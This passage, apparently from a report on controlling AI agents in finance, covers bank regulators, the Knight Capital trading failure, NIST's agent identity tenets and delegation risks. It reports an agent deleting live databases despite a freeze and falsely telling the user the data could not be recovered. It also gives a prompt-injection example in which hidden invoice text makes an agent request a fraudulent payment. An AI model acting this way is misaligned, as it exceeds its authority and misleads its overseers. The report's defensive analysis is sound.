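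A separate FDIC request is easy to confuse with it. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a consultation on the FDIC's IT examinations of banks as a whole. In it, the FDIC mentions agentic AI among the emerging threats and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments.

By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks about human oversight, vendors and "kill switches" during routine examinations, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report. By October, the questions were closer to delegated authority. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that all three agencies wanted to know what limits banks place on agents, who approves their actions,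 what stops them from exceeding their authority and how a bank can shut them down. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but a bank could prepare for an examination by answering these questions for each of its agents.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The title is the Trump administration's term for AI in general and does not refer to machines that surpass people. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out. It creates no new requirements, and examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

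The main principle in OCC (2026) is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase, however simple the technology. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting (OCC, 2026). By that standard, the invoice agent deserves more attention than a more sophisticated chatbot that helps staff write memos.

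According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), before deploying an agent and after a material change, a bank may document what the agent is and is not designed to do, which systems it may access, and when a person has to review or suspend it. The OCC suggests stating these boundaries in terms that the bank can test. For example, a bank could test "pays invoices up to €5,000 and never edits bank details" but not "automates accounts payable". An inventory may link each use to its owner, provider and permissions.

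The OCC also says that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. If version 1 of the agent correctly fixed a supplier's mistyped account number, the bank would still have a failure to investigate. This is a good rule because the same access would let through a forged change.

The OCC's AI framework is clearer about ownership than SR 26-2. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists accountable executives and use-case owners among the people a board and senior management may identify. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a human reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action, and a bank that outsources an AI system generally stays accountable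 for it.

The framework's four risk tiers are less helpful for comparing the two versions than the factors behind the rating. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes tier 4 as human-controlled use with no exposure of customer or financial data, and tier 1 as use with significant autonomy and possible customer or financial impact. A cautious bank would put both versions in tier 1, just as it would give them the same Berkeley autonomy level. The factors still differ, because the agent's actions are harder to reverse and its permissions are broader once it has access to bank details.

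### Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, included generative AI and agents in its proposed guidelines on AI risk management from the start. It consulted on the guidelines from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, and proposed giving institutions 12 months to adapt after it issues the final version. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions, whereas IMDA's framework for agents is for organisations of any kind. The final wording may differ from the consultation text.

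Under the consultation text, an institution identifies where it uses AI, keeps an up-to-date inventory and assesses how material the risk of each use is. The assessment considers the AI's impact on the institution and its stakeholders, the complexity of the technology, and how far the institution relies on it. In earlier work on AI models, MAS explained that assessing reliance includes considering how much autonomy the AI is granted and how people are involved.

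Reliance is a useful additional factor in assessing the invoice agent. Both versions use the same model, so they are equally complex. Version 2 has more impact because it pays out more money, and the bank relies on it more because clerks no longer approve invoices between €1,000 and €5,000. SR 26-2's measure of exposure would reflect the extra money but might not reflect the loss of clerk approval.

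Although MAS guidelines are not law and breaching them is not an offence, MAS can consider how well an institution follows them when it assesses the institution's risk. This gives banks more reason to follow them than the American agencies give for following SR 26-2.

### Britain's senior managers

British law attaches responsibility to individuals. Since March 2016, banks have had to give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for and a map of how those responsibilities fit together. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, if a bank breaks a regulatory requirement, regulators can penalise the senior manager in charge of the activity concerned, but they must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have been expected to take.

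The regulators' conduct rules also require a senior manager to take reasonable steps to delegate responsibilities only to an appropriate person and to oversee that person effectively. An AI agent is not a person, so the bank cannot satisfy this rule by naming the agent as the delegate. The senior manager would need to show that a suitable employee was running the agent and that somebody was checking that employee's work.

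In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its outsourcing properly. When TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who accepted a vendor's assurance that a model update changed nothing could also be asked whether they had taken reasonable steps.

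The PRA has also linked this regime to model risk. It expects a named senior manager to take overall responsibility for the model risk framework, under guidance in force since May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. It also tells banks to consider applying parts of that framework to important decision rules that are not strictly models. SR 26-2 does not cover such rules.

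However, a statement of responsibilities covers a whole area, such as finance or operations. The bank could raise the invoice agent's limit to €5,000 and add the editing tool without changing the statement. The regime therefore establishes who is responsible for the agent, but not what the agent may do. It still encourages record-keeping indirectly, because managers who may have to prove that they took reasonable steps have a strong personal reason to keep a signed copy of each limit. The bank would also need to decide whether the head of operations or the head of finance is responsible for the agent, because a regulator could question both.

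### Is general risk management enough?

There is a good case for leaving agents out of model risk guidance. The main danger in version 2 is a lack of segregation of duties, which banks have guarded against among human staff for decades. Model validators are not especially qualified to judge this danger. Detailed rules for agents would also go out of date quickly, but SR 11-7 remained in place for 15 years. On supervision, Harker (2026) similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use on these systems.

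Critics reply that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. The *American Banker* piece accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for large language models, but objects that examiners will still ask how a bank monitors and challenges its agents. It overstates its case in calling SR 26-2 silent on what replaces the old expectations, since the footnote refers banks to their own risk management and governance. But the footnote doesn't describe adequate controls for an agent, so a bank might not learn that its controls are inadequate until an examiner objects to them.

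State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which excluded agentic AI (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). In September the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks.

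The OCC's framework has since addressed much of the criticism for banks the OCC supervises. It covers permitted actions, owners and material changes, the three things most needed in the invoice agent's record. But it is written for examiners, describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and does not bind the Federal Reserve, the FDIC or the states. A banking group with several supervisors might have to explain the same agent in different ways.

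On balance, the agencies were right to keep an agent's limits out of model validation, but they should have said from the start what banks need to record about them. General risk management works for the invoice agent only if the bank's existing records have a place to record the €5,000 limit and the ban on editing bank details. The earlier frameworks show how easily a company can leave these out.

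The *American Banker* piece ends with the question of whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each of its agents without making a phone call. This test is fair but incomplete, because the person named may have no power to lower the agent's limit.

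## Knight Capital: limits on automated trading that were not enforced

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its automated trading software. One of the company's limits was so low that the faulty trades probably exceeded it within a second, but no software enforced that limit. The case predates AI agents, but it is unusually well documented because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, investigated it and published its findings.

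### The market access rule

A broker with market access can send orders directly to a stock exchange. Some brokers used to let customers such as hedge funds trade under the broker's identifier without checks, a practice called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not know about them until afterwards. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which ended naked access. The rule also covers brokers that trade for themselves.

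The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a malfunctioning program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that financial limits had to be automatic and apply before an order reached the market.

Under the rule, which is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must:

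- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold
- reject orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size, or because they look like duplicates
- keep these controls under its own "direct and exclusive control"
- keep a written description of the controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year
- have its chief executive certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place

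A capital threshold limits the total value at stake. The check for erroneous orders can also limit the volume of orders, because a broker may apply it to all the orders in a short period as well as to each one. The invoice agent's €5,000 limit applies to one payment at a time, so it limits neither the total value nor the number of payments.

A commenter on the draft rule asked the SEC to count only completed trades towards the thresholds. The SEC refused because exposure builds up too quickly, although it lets brokers discount open orders that are unlikely to be filled. A cap on the invoice agent's total payments should likewise count payments as soon as the agent schedules them. If the cap counted them only when the bank sent them the next morning, the agent could schedule any amount overnight.

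The SEC argued that brokers should have exclusive control of trading limits because customers who ran their own limits would in effect be policing themselves. A broker may buy its control software from an independent supplier, but only the broker may decide to adjust the limits. The invoice agent would likewise be policing itself if it could change its payment limit, so it should have no access to that setting.

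Several firms wanted a chief risk officer, a chief compliance officer or an outside firm to sign the certificate. The SEC insisted on the chief executive because of the risks involved and because markets and brokers' businesses keep changing.

The rule doesn't specify threshold amounts. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says a broker should be able to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. A system that sends an excessive order and immediately tries to cancel it doesn't comply. A broker may raise a threshold after hitting it, but has to follow its procedures and record the reasons.

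In June 2026 the SEC proposed amending the market access rule to conform with its planned rescission of a separate trading rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026).

### What happened on 1 August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years. Knight, which accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in listed American shares, used a router called SMARS. To fill each customer's order, called a parent order, the router sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges.

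In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of the router, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had used a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. If anything activated the old code after that, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was full.

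In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. Knight's new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. It installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

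At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg and kept sending child orders for customer orders that it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but didn't pass this on to the router. The router made over 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

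Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it would have to buy back. The fault also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of the trades and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

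In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of its loss, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the SEC (2013), the case was the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Which limits the software enforced

Knight had plenty of controls. The table shows how each of them worked on the day.

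| Control | Did software enforce it? | Why it didn't stop the trading |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | Yes | The 212 customer orders were genuine |
| Cap on an order's price, at 9.5 per cent from the market price | Yes | It didn't apply to orders for the opening auction, which included the 212 |
| Automatic shutdown of some strategies in one trading group | Yes | It didn't cover the router |
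| $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares | No | Nothing connected the account to the router |
| PMON, a screen that showed the firm's positions | No | It relied on people watching, sent no alerts and didn't display the limits |
| Capital threshold for the whole firm | No | Knight had none that could block orders |

The $2 million limit applied to the 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled customer order. Power Peg produced this kind of trade. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, an average of almost $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At that rate, they would have exceeded the limit in less than a second.

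Even a much looser limit of $100 million would have helped if it had been able to stop the router. At the same pace, the account would have reached that limit after about 40 seconds. Knight would have lost about $7 million if the loss had been proportional to the size of the positions. This is a rough estimate, because the pace of trading varied and a smaller position is usually easier to sell.

Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. But anyone watching PMON had to remember the limits, its display lagged when trading was heavy, and the 33 Account held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones had come from.

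Knight's reviews missed these weaknesses because its compliance department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An auditor who only checks that the invoice agent's €5,000 limit works makes a similar mistake. Knight's written description of its controls was also so incomplete that staff had to correct it before they could evaluate the controls.

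Knight had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### What the chief executive certified

Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but it did not state that Knight's controls complied. The SEC treated this as a violation, although it accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error, and all eight believed that Knight complied.

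Better wording in the certificate would not have prevented the loss. Knight's reviews had never considered a fault in the router, so the chief executive would have signed a false statement in good faith. Certification is still useful if it makes the signer ask harder questions. For the invoice agent, the finance director could refuse to sign until someone had submitted a €5,001 test invoice and shown that the payment system blocked it.

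### A risk register for 31 July 2012

The entry below is invented, but it uses only facts that Knight's staff could have established the day before the failure.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The router sends orders that no customer wants, and Knight loses money reversing the trades |
| Authority in force | Send child orders only until the customer's order is full |
| Risk sources | New code installed since 27 July; a reused flag; Power Peg code not in use since 2003 and not retested since 2005 |
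| Exposure | Up to $360 million of orders a minute, at the rate in the SEC's 2010 example |
| Controls that can stop orders | Checks on incoming orders; price cap, except for the opening auction |
| Controls that rely on people | $2 million limit on the 33 Account; PMON |
| Missing controls | Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it; capital threshold that blocks orders |
| Risk owner | A named executive who may disconnect the router without asking anyone |
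| Change trigger | Before new code handles live orders, a second technician checks all eight servers and confirms that the old code is gone |
| Warning signs | Any error message from the router before the market opens, sent to a named person |

Of the missing controls, the change trigger is the most likely to have prevented the loss, and it would have taken little effort. The SEC found that a simple double-check could have identified the missed server and averted the events of 1 August. Knight could still have done this on the afternoon before, when it was too late to add most of the other controls.

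Sending the emails to a named person might also have worked. That person would have had almost 90 minutes to ask why the router was reporting an error in a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. But the message didn't indicate how serious the danger was, and a busy technician might have left it until later.

A risk owner with the power to disconnect the router would probably have reduced the loss but not prevented it. The SEC's order doesn't identify anyone at Knight who clearly had both responsibility for the risk and the power to disconnect the router, and Knight had no guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system. If someone had disconnected the router after five minutes, Knight would have lost about $51 million, assuming it lost money at the average pace.

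The missing controls would have taken longer to build, so listing them on 31 July would have been too late. But they would have protected Knight against more than a missed server. Comparing orders received with orders sent would have shown a few hundred customer orders turning into millions of trades, whatever the cause. The invoice agent's check, which combines one supplier's invoices against one order, serves the same purpose.

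### Keeping the limits in force

Some brokers still have trouble managing their limits. The *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, describes firms that lack adequate procedures for changing limits during the day. These firms may fail to require approval for a change, record the reason for it, or make sure that a temporary increase ends. The invoice company could easily make the same mistake by raising the agent's limit to €10,000 for the year-end rush and not lowering it in January. Setting the increase to expire automatically in the payment system would be safer than relying on a calendar reminder.

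FINRA also distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order that would breach a threshold, from soft blocks, which hold an order until a person reviews it. It recommends recording the reasons for each release and having a supervisor check them separately. For the invoice agent, a hard block would suit payments that exceed the value of the purchase order, and a soft block would suit payments made on an unusually busy day, since the extra activity might have an innocent explanation.

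### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Knight's router followed fixed rules, so Power Peg would have failed the same way every time it ran the same code on the same order. One test in 2005 could have exposed the fault. An AI agent chooses among actions that nobody has listed, and it may handle the same forged invoice correctly one day and wrongly the next. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an article for FINRA, Ruppert describes agents as working "without predefined rules or logic programming" and warns that they may exceed the authority their users intended. Some brokers are beginning to explore agents that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades.

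Limits on value remain useful because they don't depend on how the software reached its decision. Finder's *What happens to your money* describes an AI trading bot that sent a stranger its entire cryptocurrency holdings instead of a small tip in February 2026, even though its instructions included "make no mistakes". The holdings were worth about a quarter of a million dollars by the bot's own account. A cap on transfer size would have stopped the payment. Some trading platforms that now offer agents to retail customers have such limits. Coinbase, for example, lets customers cap the size of each trade and the capital available to the agent.

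These limits have to be outside the agent's control, just as the SEC required brokers to keep limits on customers' trading outside the customers' control. This matters more for an AI agent than it did for Knight's router, because an agent may be able to look for a way around a block, which the router could not do.

Unused functions are also more dangerous with AI agents. Power Peg stayed dormant for nine years until an order arrived with the right flag, but an AI agent may find a forgotten tool on its own while looking for a way to finish a task. If the invoice company returns from version 2 to version 1, it should therefore disconnect the editing tool as well as lower the payment limit.

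Knight's attempted repair is also a warning that restoring earlier software can be unsafe, because that software may not suit what has changed around it. If the invoice agent starts paying invoices twice, the head of finance should stop all payments before anyone tries restoring the previous model, because late payments to suppliers are much easier to correct than a second day of duplicates.

Limits on value and volume work best against faults like Knight's, which produce far too many transactions. They work less well when an agent makes a normal number of payments to the wrong accounts, as in the whole-day failure that would cost the invoice company €132,500. They are weaker still against a single bad choice. The bank-details fraud takes one edit and one payment of €4,800, which no sensible cap would block. A coding agent that deletes a live database, as one on the Replit platform did in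 2025, spends no money. To prevent such errors, a company also has to restrict the kinds of action an agent can take.

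## NIST's identity principles: turning authority into permissions

To restrict the kinds of action an AI agent takes, a company's systems must recognise the agent and check each request against the agent's permissions. Companies have long done this for employees and ordinary software through identity and access management. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves each company to enforce an agent's authority, but NIST has a separate project on extending identity and access management to agents.

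NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) started the project in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026). Its questions included how companies might identify their agents and what information about each agent is essential. The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten principles, which it calls tenets, based partly on those responses.

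### How an agent gets access

Before the invoice agent can pay anyone, it needs an identity and a credential. The identity is a record that distinguishes the agent from every other user of the company's systems. The credential, such as a password or a cryptographic key, proves that a request comes from that identity. The payment system checks the credential (authentication) and then decides whether the agent may take the requested action (authorisation). Under version 2, the system would authorise a payment of €4,800 and refuse one of €5,001.

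Authorisation in this sense is only a permission, because the payment system applies whatever limit someone entered. If an engineer types €50,000 instead of €5,000, the system will authorise a €40,000 payment that no manager agreed to.

Many agents use an API key as their credential. This is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to another service. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* argues that the key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that has it can use it. Keys also tend to give broad access and remain valid for a long time, and companies often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

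An access token can be much narrower, because the company can issue it for a stated purpose and period. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving software access without sharing a password, already supports such tokens. Another standard ties a token to a secret key that only the agent holds, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it without the key.

A token with a short lifetime can still allow large losses. Suppose a thief steals a token that is valid for ten minutes and allows payments of up to €5,000 each. If the payment system accepts one payment a second, the thief can schedule 600 payments worth €3 million. A token that allows only one payment would limit the loss to €5,000, even if it stayed valid all day.

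### Why a borrowed account hides who decided

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an employee's login. Suppose the invoice agent uses a senior clerk's account, and the log shows that this account changed a supplier's bank details at 10:02 and paid the supplier €4,800 at 10:05. The clerk may have done both, told the agent to pay the invoice without knowing about the new bank details, or had no involvement at all. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, calls this an accountability gap. The head of finance could not tell whether to retrain the clerk or reduce the agent's authority.

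NIST adds that shared credentials undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so that they cannot later deny it. This matters especially for payments. A clerk accused of sending money to a fraudster could blame the agent that shares their credentials, and the company would have no evidence of which of them sent it.

Borrowed accounts can also defeat segregation of duties. Many accounting systems prevent the user who edited a supplier's bank details from releasing the next payment to that supplier. If an agent edits the details through one clerk's account and pays through another's, the system records two different users and allows the payment. The same rule would block the payment if the agent used its own account for both steps.

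An agent that borrows an employee's account also gets all of that employee's permissions, including ones it doesn't need. A senior clerk, for example, might be allowed to issue refunds or view colleagues' expenses, neither of which the agent needs to do. NIST warns that this problem is common when employees run agents on their own computers, because the agent can then act as the employee in every program the employee uses. If a company allows this, NIST recommends confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can reach only selected files and tools.

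### The ten tenets

NIST set out the tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). They cover both agents that companies run and agents that act for consumers. The table groups them by purpose, following the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and applies them to version 2 of the invoice agent, which has no access to bank details.

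| Purpose | What the tenets call for | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | An identity distinct from the people and systems the agent works for | Its own account in the payment system and the supplier database |
| Traceable delegation | A link from the agent back to whoever launched it | An account record that names the person who launched it |
| Minimal and temporary access | Access that is narrow, expires and can be withdrawn | Payments up to €5,000, until the next quarterly review |
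| Human involvement | People take part when the stakes rise | A clerk approves every payment above €5,000 |
| Separation of permission from choice | What the agent may do does not depend on what it decides to try | The payment system applies the limit, whatever the model concludes |
| Tamper-evident records | A log the agent cannot alter, in which any change would show | A payment log stored where the agent's account has no access |

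Minimal access follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving each user only the access its task requires. Companies often apply it badly to employees, who collect access rights as they change roles and seldom lose any. NIST expects excess access to have worse consequences with agents, because an agent may try several routes to its goal and use tools or data that nobody expected it to touch. For example, an agent looking for a way to pay an invoice might open a supplier database that an employee with the same unnecessary access may never open.

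Separating permission from choice has two parts. First, the rules belong in software outside the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance from specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who warn that an agent's written instructions can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden." They recommend a policy engine, a program that checks each action against written rules before it happens and blocks anything the rules don't allow. Second, access decisions should be deterministic, meaning the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. A model might accept a persuasive explanation for a €6,000 payment one day and reject it the next, but a policy engine applies the same rules to the payment regardless of the explanation.

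NIST is wary of asking people for too many approvals. Its August post compares the danger to an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person taps "approve" to stop them. One alternative is to have a person approve a plan in advance. For example, a clerk could approve a list of twelve large invoices with their amounts and accounts, and the payment system would refuse anything not on the list. NIST also warns about agents that ask people for information mid-task. If the invoice agent asks a clerk for a password and the clerk supplies it, the agent is again using a borrowed account.

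The tenets are weaker on risk ownership. An engineer may have launched the invoice agent, while the head of operations authorised it and the head of finance answers for the losses. Linking the agent to the engineer would help investigators, but they still would not know who has to decide whether the agent keeps its authority. The agent's account record should therefore also include the authorising manager, the risk owner and the register entry number.

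Temporary access, such as the monthly credential of Terminal 3's payroll agent, prompts regular re-authorisation. But an engineer who dislikes the interruptions may write a script that automatically renews the agent's right to pay. The company can prevent this by requiring the risk owner's signature for renewal, ideally through a machine-readable record of the agent's authority.

### One payment and two handovers

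Sub-delegation means an agent passes part of its authority to another agent or service. Suppose the invoice company's invoice agent matches invoices to orders, a separate payment agent schedules payments for several departments, and an outside service confirms that a bank account belongs to the supplier. A supplier then sends an invoice for €3,200.

| Who receives the authority | From whom | What the recipient may do | When it expires |
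|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Head of operations, with the head of finance's signature | Read supplier records and pay any matched invoice up to €5,000 to the account on file | At the next quarterly review |
| Payment agent | Invoice agent | Read this supplier's bank details and schedule one payment of €3,200 to that account | After ten minutes |
| Account-checking service | Payment agent | Read this supplier's name and account number once | After one minute |

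Each recipient gets fewer permissions than the party before it. A thief who stole the payment agent's token could use it only to pay the real supplier €3,200 a few minutes early. The checking service cannot pay anyone.

The Cloud Security Alliance describes a way to enforce this. Each handover produces a cryptographically signed record of who authorised whom, when, and for what, and permissions "can only narrow, never expand." The payment system can then verify the whole chain before it acts. The last recipient may take only actions allowed at all three stages, and its payment limit is the lowest in the chain.

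A fraudulent payment can go through if the payment system checks only the permissions of the last agent in the chain. Suppose the payment agent has a standing permission to pay up to €50,000 to any account, because the property department uses it for rent deposits. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the invoice agent to request an urgent payment of €40,000 to a new account, an attack known as prompt injection. The invoice agent cannot pay €40,000 itself, but it can ask the payment agent to. The payment system checks the payment agent's limit and sends the money because the amount is below €50,000.

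This is a confused-deputy error, in which a program with broad authority uses it on behalf of somebody who has less. The name comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a protected folder. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output to the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the file.

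In the invoice case, the most the invoice agent can cause the company to pay has risen from €5,000 to €50,000, although nobody has changed a limit. The log does little to reveal this because it records a properly identified payment agent making a payment within its limit. *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, an article by the software vendor Zuplo, quotes May 2026 guidance from six national cyber agencies, which warns that such logs "appear legitimate and delay detection."

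According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy requires combining several of NIST's tenets. Proper delegation would attach the invoice agent's €5,000 limit to its request. Least privilege would remove the payment agent's standing right to pay €50,000 to anyone and give it a separate token for each rent deposit instead. Keeping the policy outside both models would prevent the hidden text from changing the rule. Deterministic decisions would ensure that the €40,000 payment was refused every time the agent requested it.

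The same error could undo the company's ban on editing bank details. If the purchasing department had an agent that maintained supplier records, the invoice agent might ask it to edit the details. An auditor who tried to edit an account through the invoice agent's login would see the system refuse and report that the control worked. A better test is to send the invoice agent a forged request to change a supplier's bank details and see whether the supplier's record changes by any route.

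### What current standards cannot yet do

NIST concedes that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Long chains of delegation are one of the gaps. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that the NCCoE's concept paper treats delegation from one agent to a second and then a third as an open question. Transaction Tokens, a standard still in development, would carry the details of the original request along such a chain.

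Another gap is that a shop may be unable to tell a customer from the customer's agent when the agent logs in with the customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that would link agents to their users, but NIST describes this work as in its early phases. There may also be no standards for how often an agent should ask a person for approval.

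Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said standards are normally much more mature when the NCCoE takes up a subject. He also said that specialists disagree on whether to adapt existing standards or start again, though the larger group favours adapting them. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) takes the other side, calling traditional identity systems "fundamentally inadequate" for large groups of interacting agents because they were designed for human users and unchanging machines.

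Each position is reasonable for a different kind of company. The invoice company has a handful of agents and controls its own payment system, so it can use existing standards to give each agent an account, issue narrow tokens and block payments above the limit. A company whose agents hire other companies' agents, which hire others in turn, cannot yet rely on every party to pass on the original limits. Until it can, it would be safer to prohibit the first recipient from delegating further.

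The NCCoE plans to run demonstrations with commercially available products and to publish a practice guide with example designs at the end of the project. One demonstration it has outlined covers agents in software development, which is a sensible choice because coding agents have damaged live databases.

### Replit and the freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his posts at the time, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

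The agent told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so an agent working on new code would not be connected to real records. It also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

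The freeze clearly limited the agent's delegated authority, but it existed only as an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete live data. A similar gap arises when a finance director withdraws the invoice agent's right to pay on a Friday but the configuration does not change until Monday. If the invoice company wants no payments during its year-end audit, it should suspend the agent's payment credential instead of telling the agent to wait.

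NIST's tenets would have helped to different degrees. A separate identity would have made little difference, since nobody doubted which agent had deleted the data. Least privilege would have prevented the loss, because an agent writing code during a freeze does not need to delete live records. Requiring approval for destructive commands would probably have prevented it too, if Lemkin had read the request.

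Independent records would have been useful afterwards, because the agent wrongly reported that Lemkin could not recover the data. If he had believed it, he might have spent days rebuilding records that he could restore at once. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and not as evidence.

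In May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses, found mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the live database and its backups, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Least privilege would have restricted the agent's access to the backups as well as the database. The specialists quoted by Help Net Security recommend keeping backups that nobody can alter in storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach.

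Replit's separation of databases is a good remedy for an agent that only writes code, but companies increasingly want agents to update the live database too, which requires some access to real data. The company could let such an agent add new fields but not delete existing ones, and grant permission for one update at a time. A badly written update could still corrupt records without deleting any, so the company would also need a backup.

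*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) distinguishes an agent that takes significant actions nobody instructed, as Replit's did, from one that follows an attacker's hidden instructions, as in the €40,000 payment. A risk register can use this distinction in the column that classifies causes.

### What permissions cannot express

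The next table turns the invoice agent's version 2 authority, which again excludes access to bank details, into permissions that software can check. The last column lists what remains unchecked.

| Delegated authority | Permission | What the software does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Pay supplier invoices up to €5,000 | Release single payments up to €5,000 to accounts on file | Whether the company owes the money |
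| Prepare larger invoices for a person | Create draft payments but not release them | Whether the draft gives the clerk the facts that matter |
| Edit supplier addresses and contacts | Write to those fields only | Whether the supplier asked for the change |
| Ask suppliers for missing delivery notes | Send email to addresses on file | What else the email discloses |

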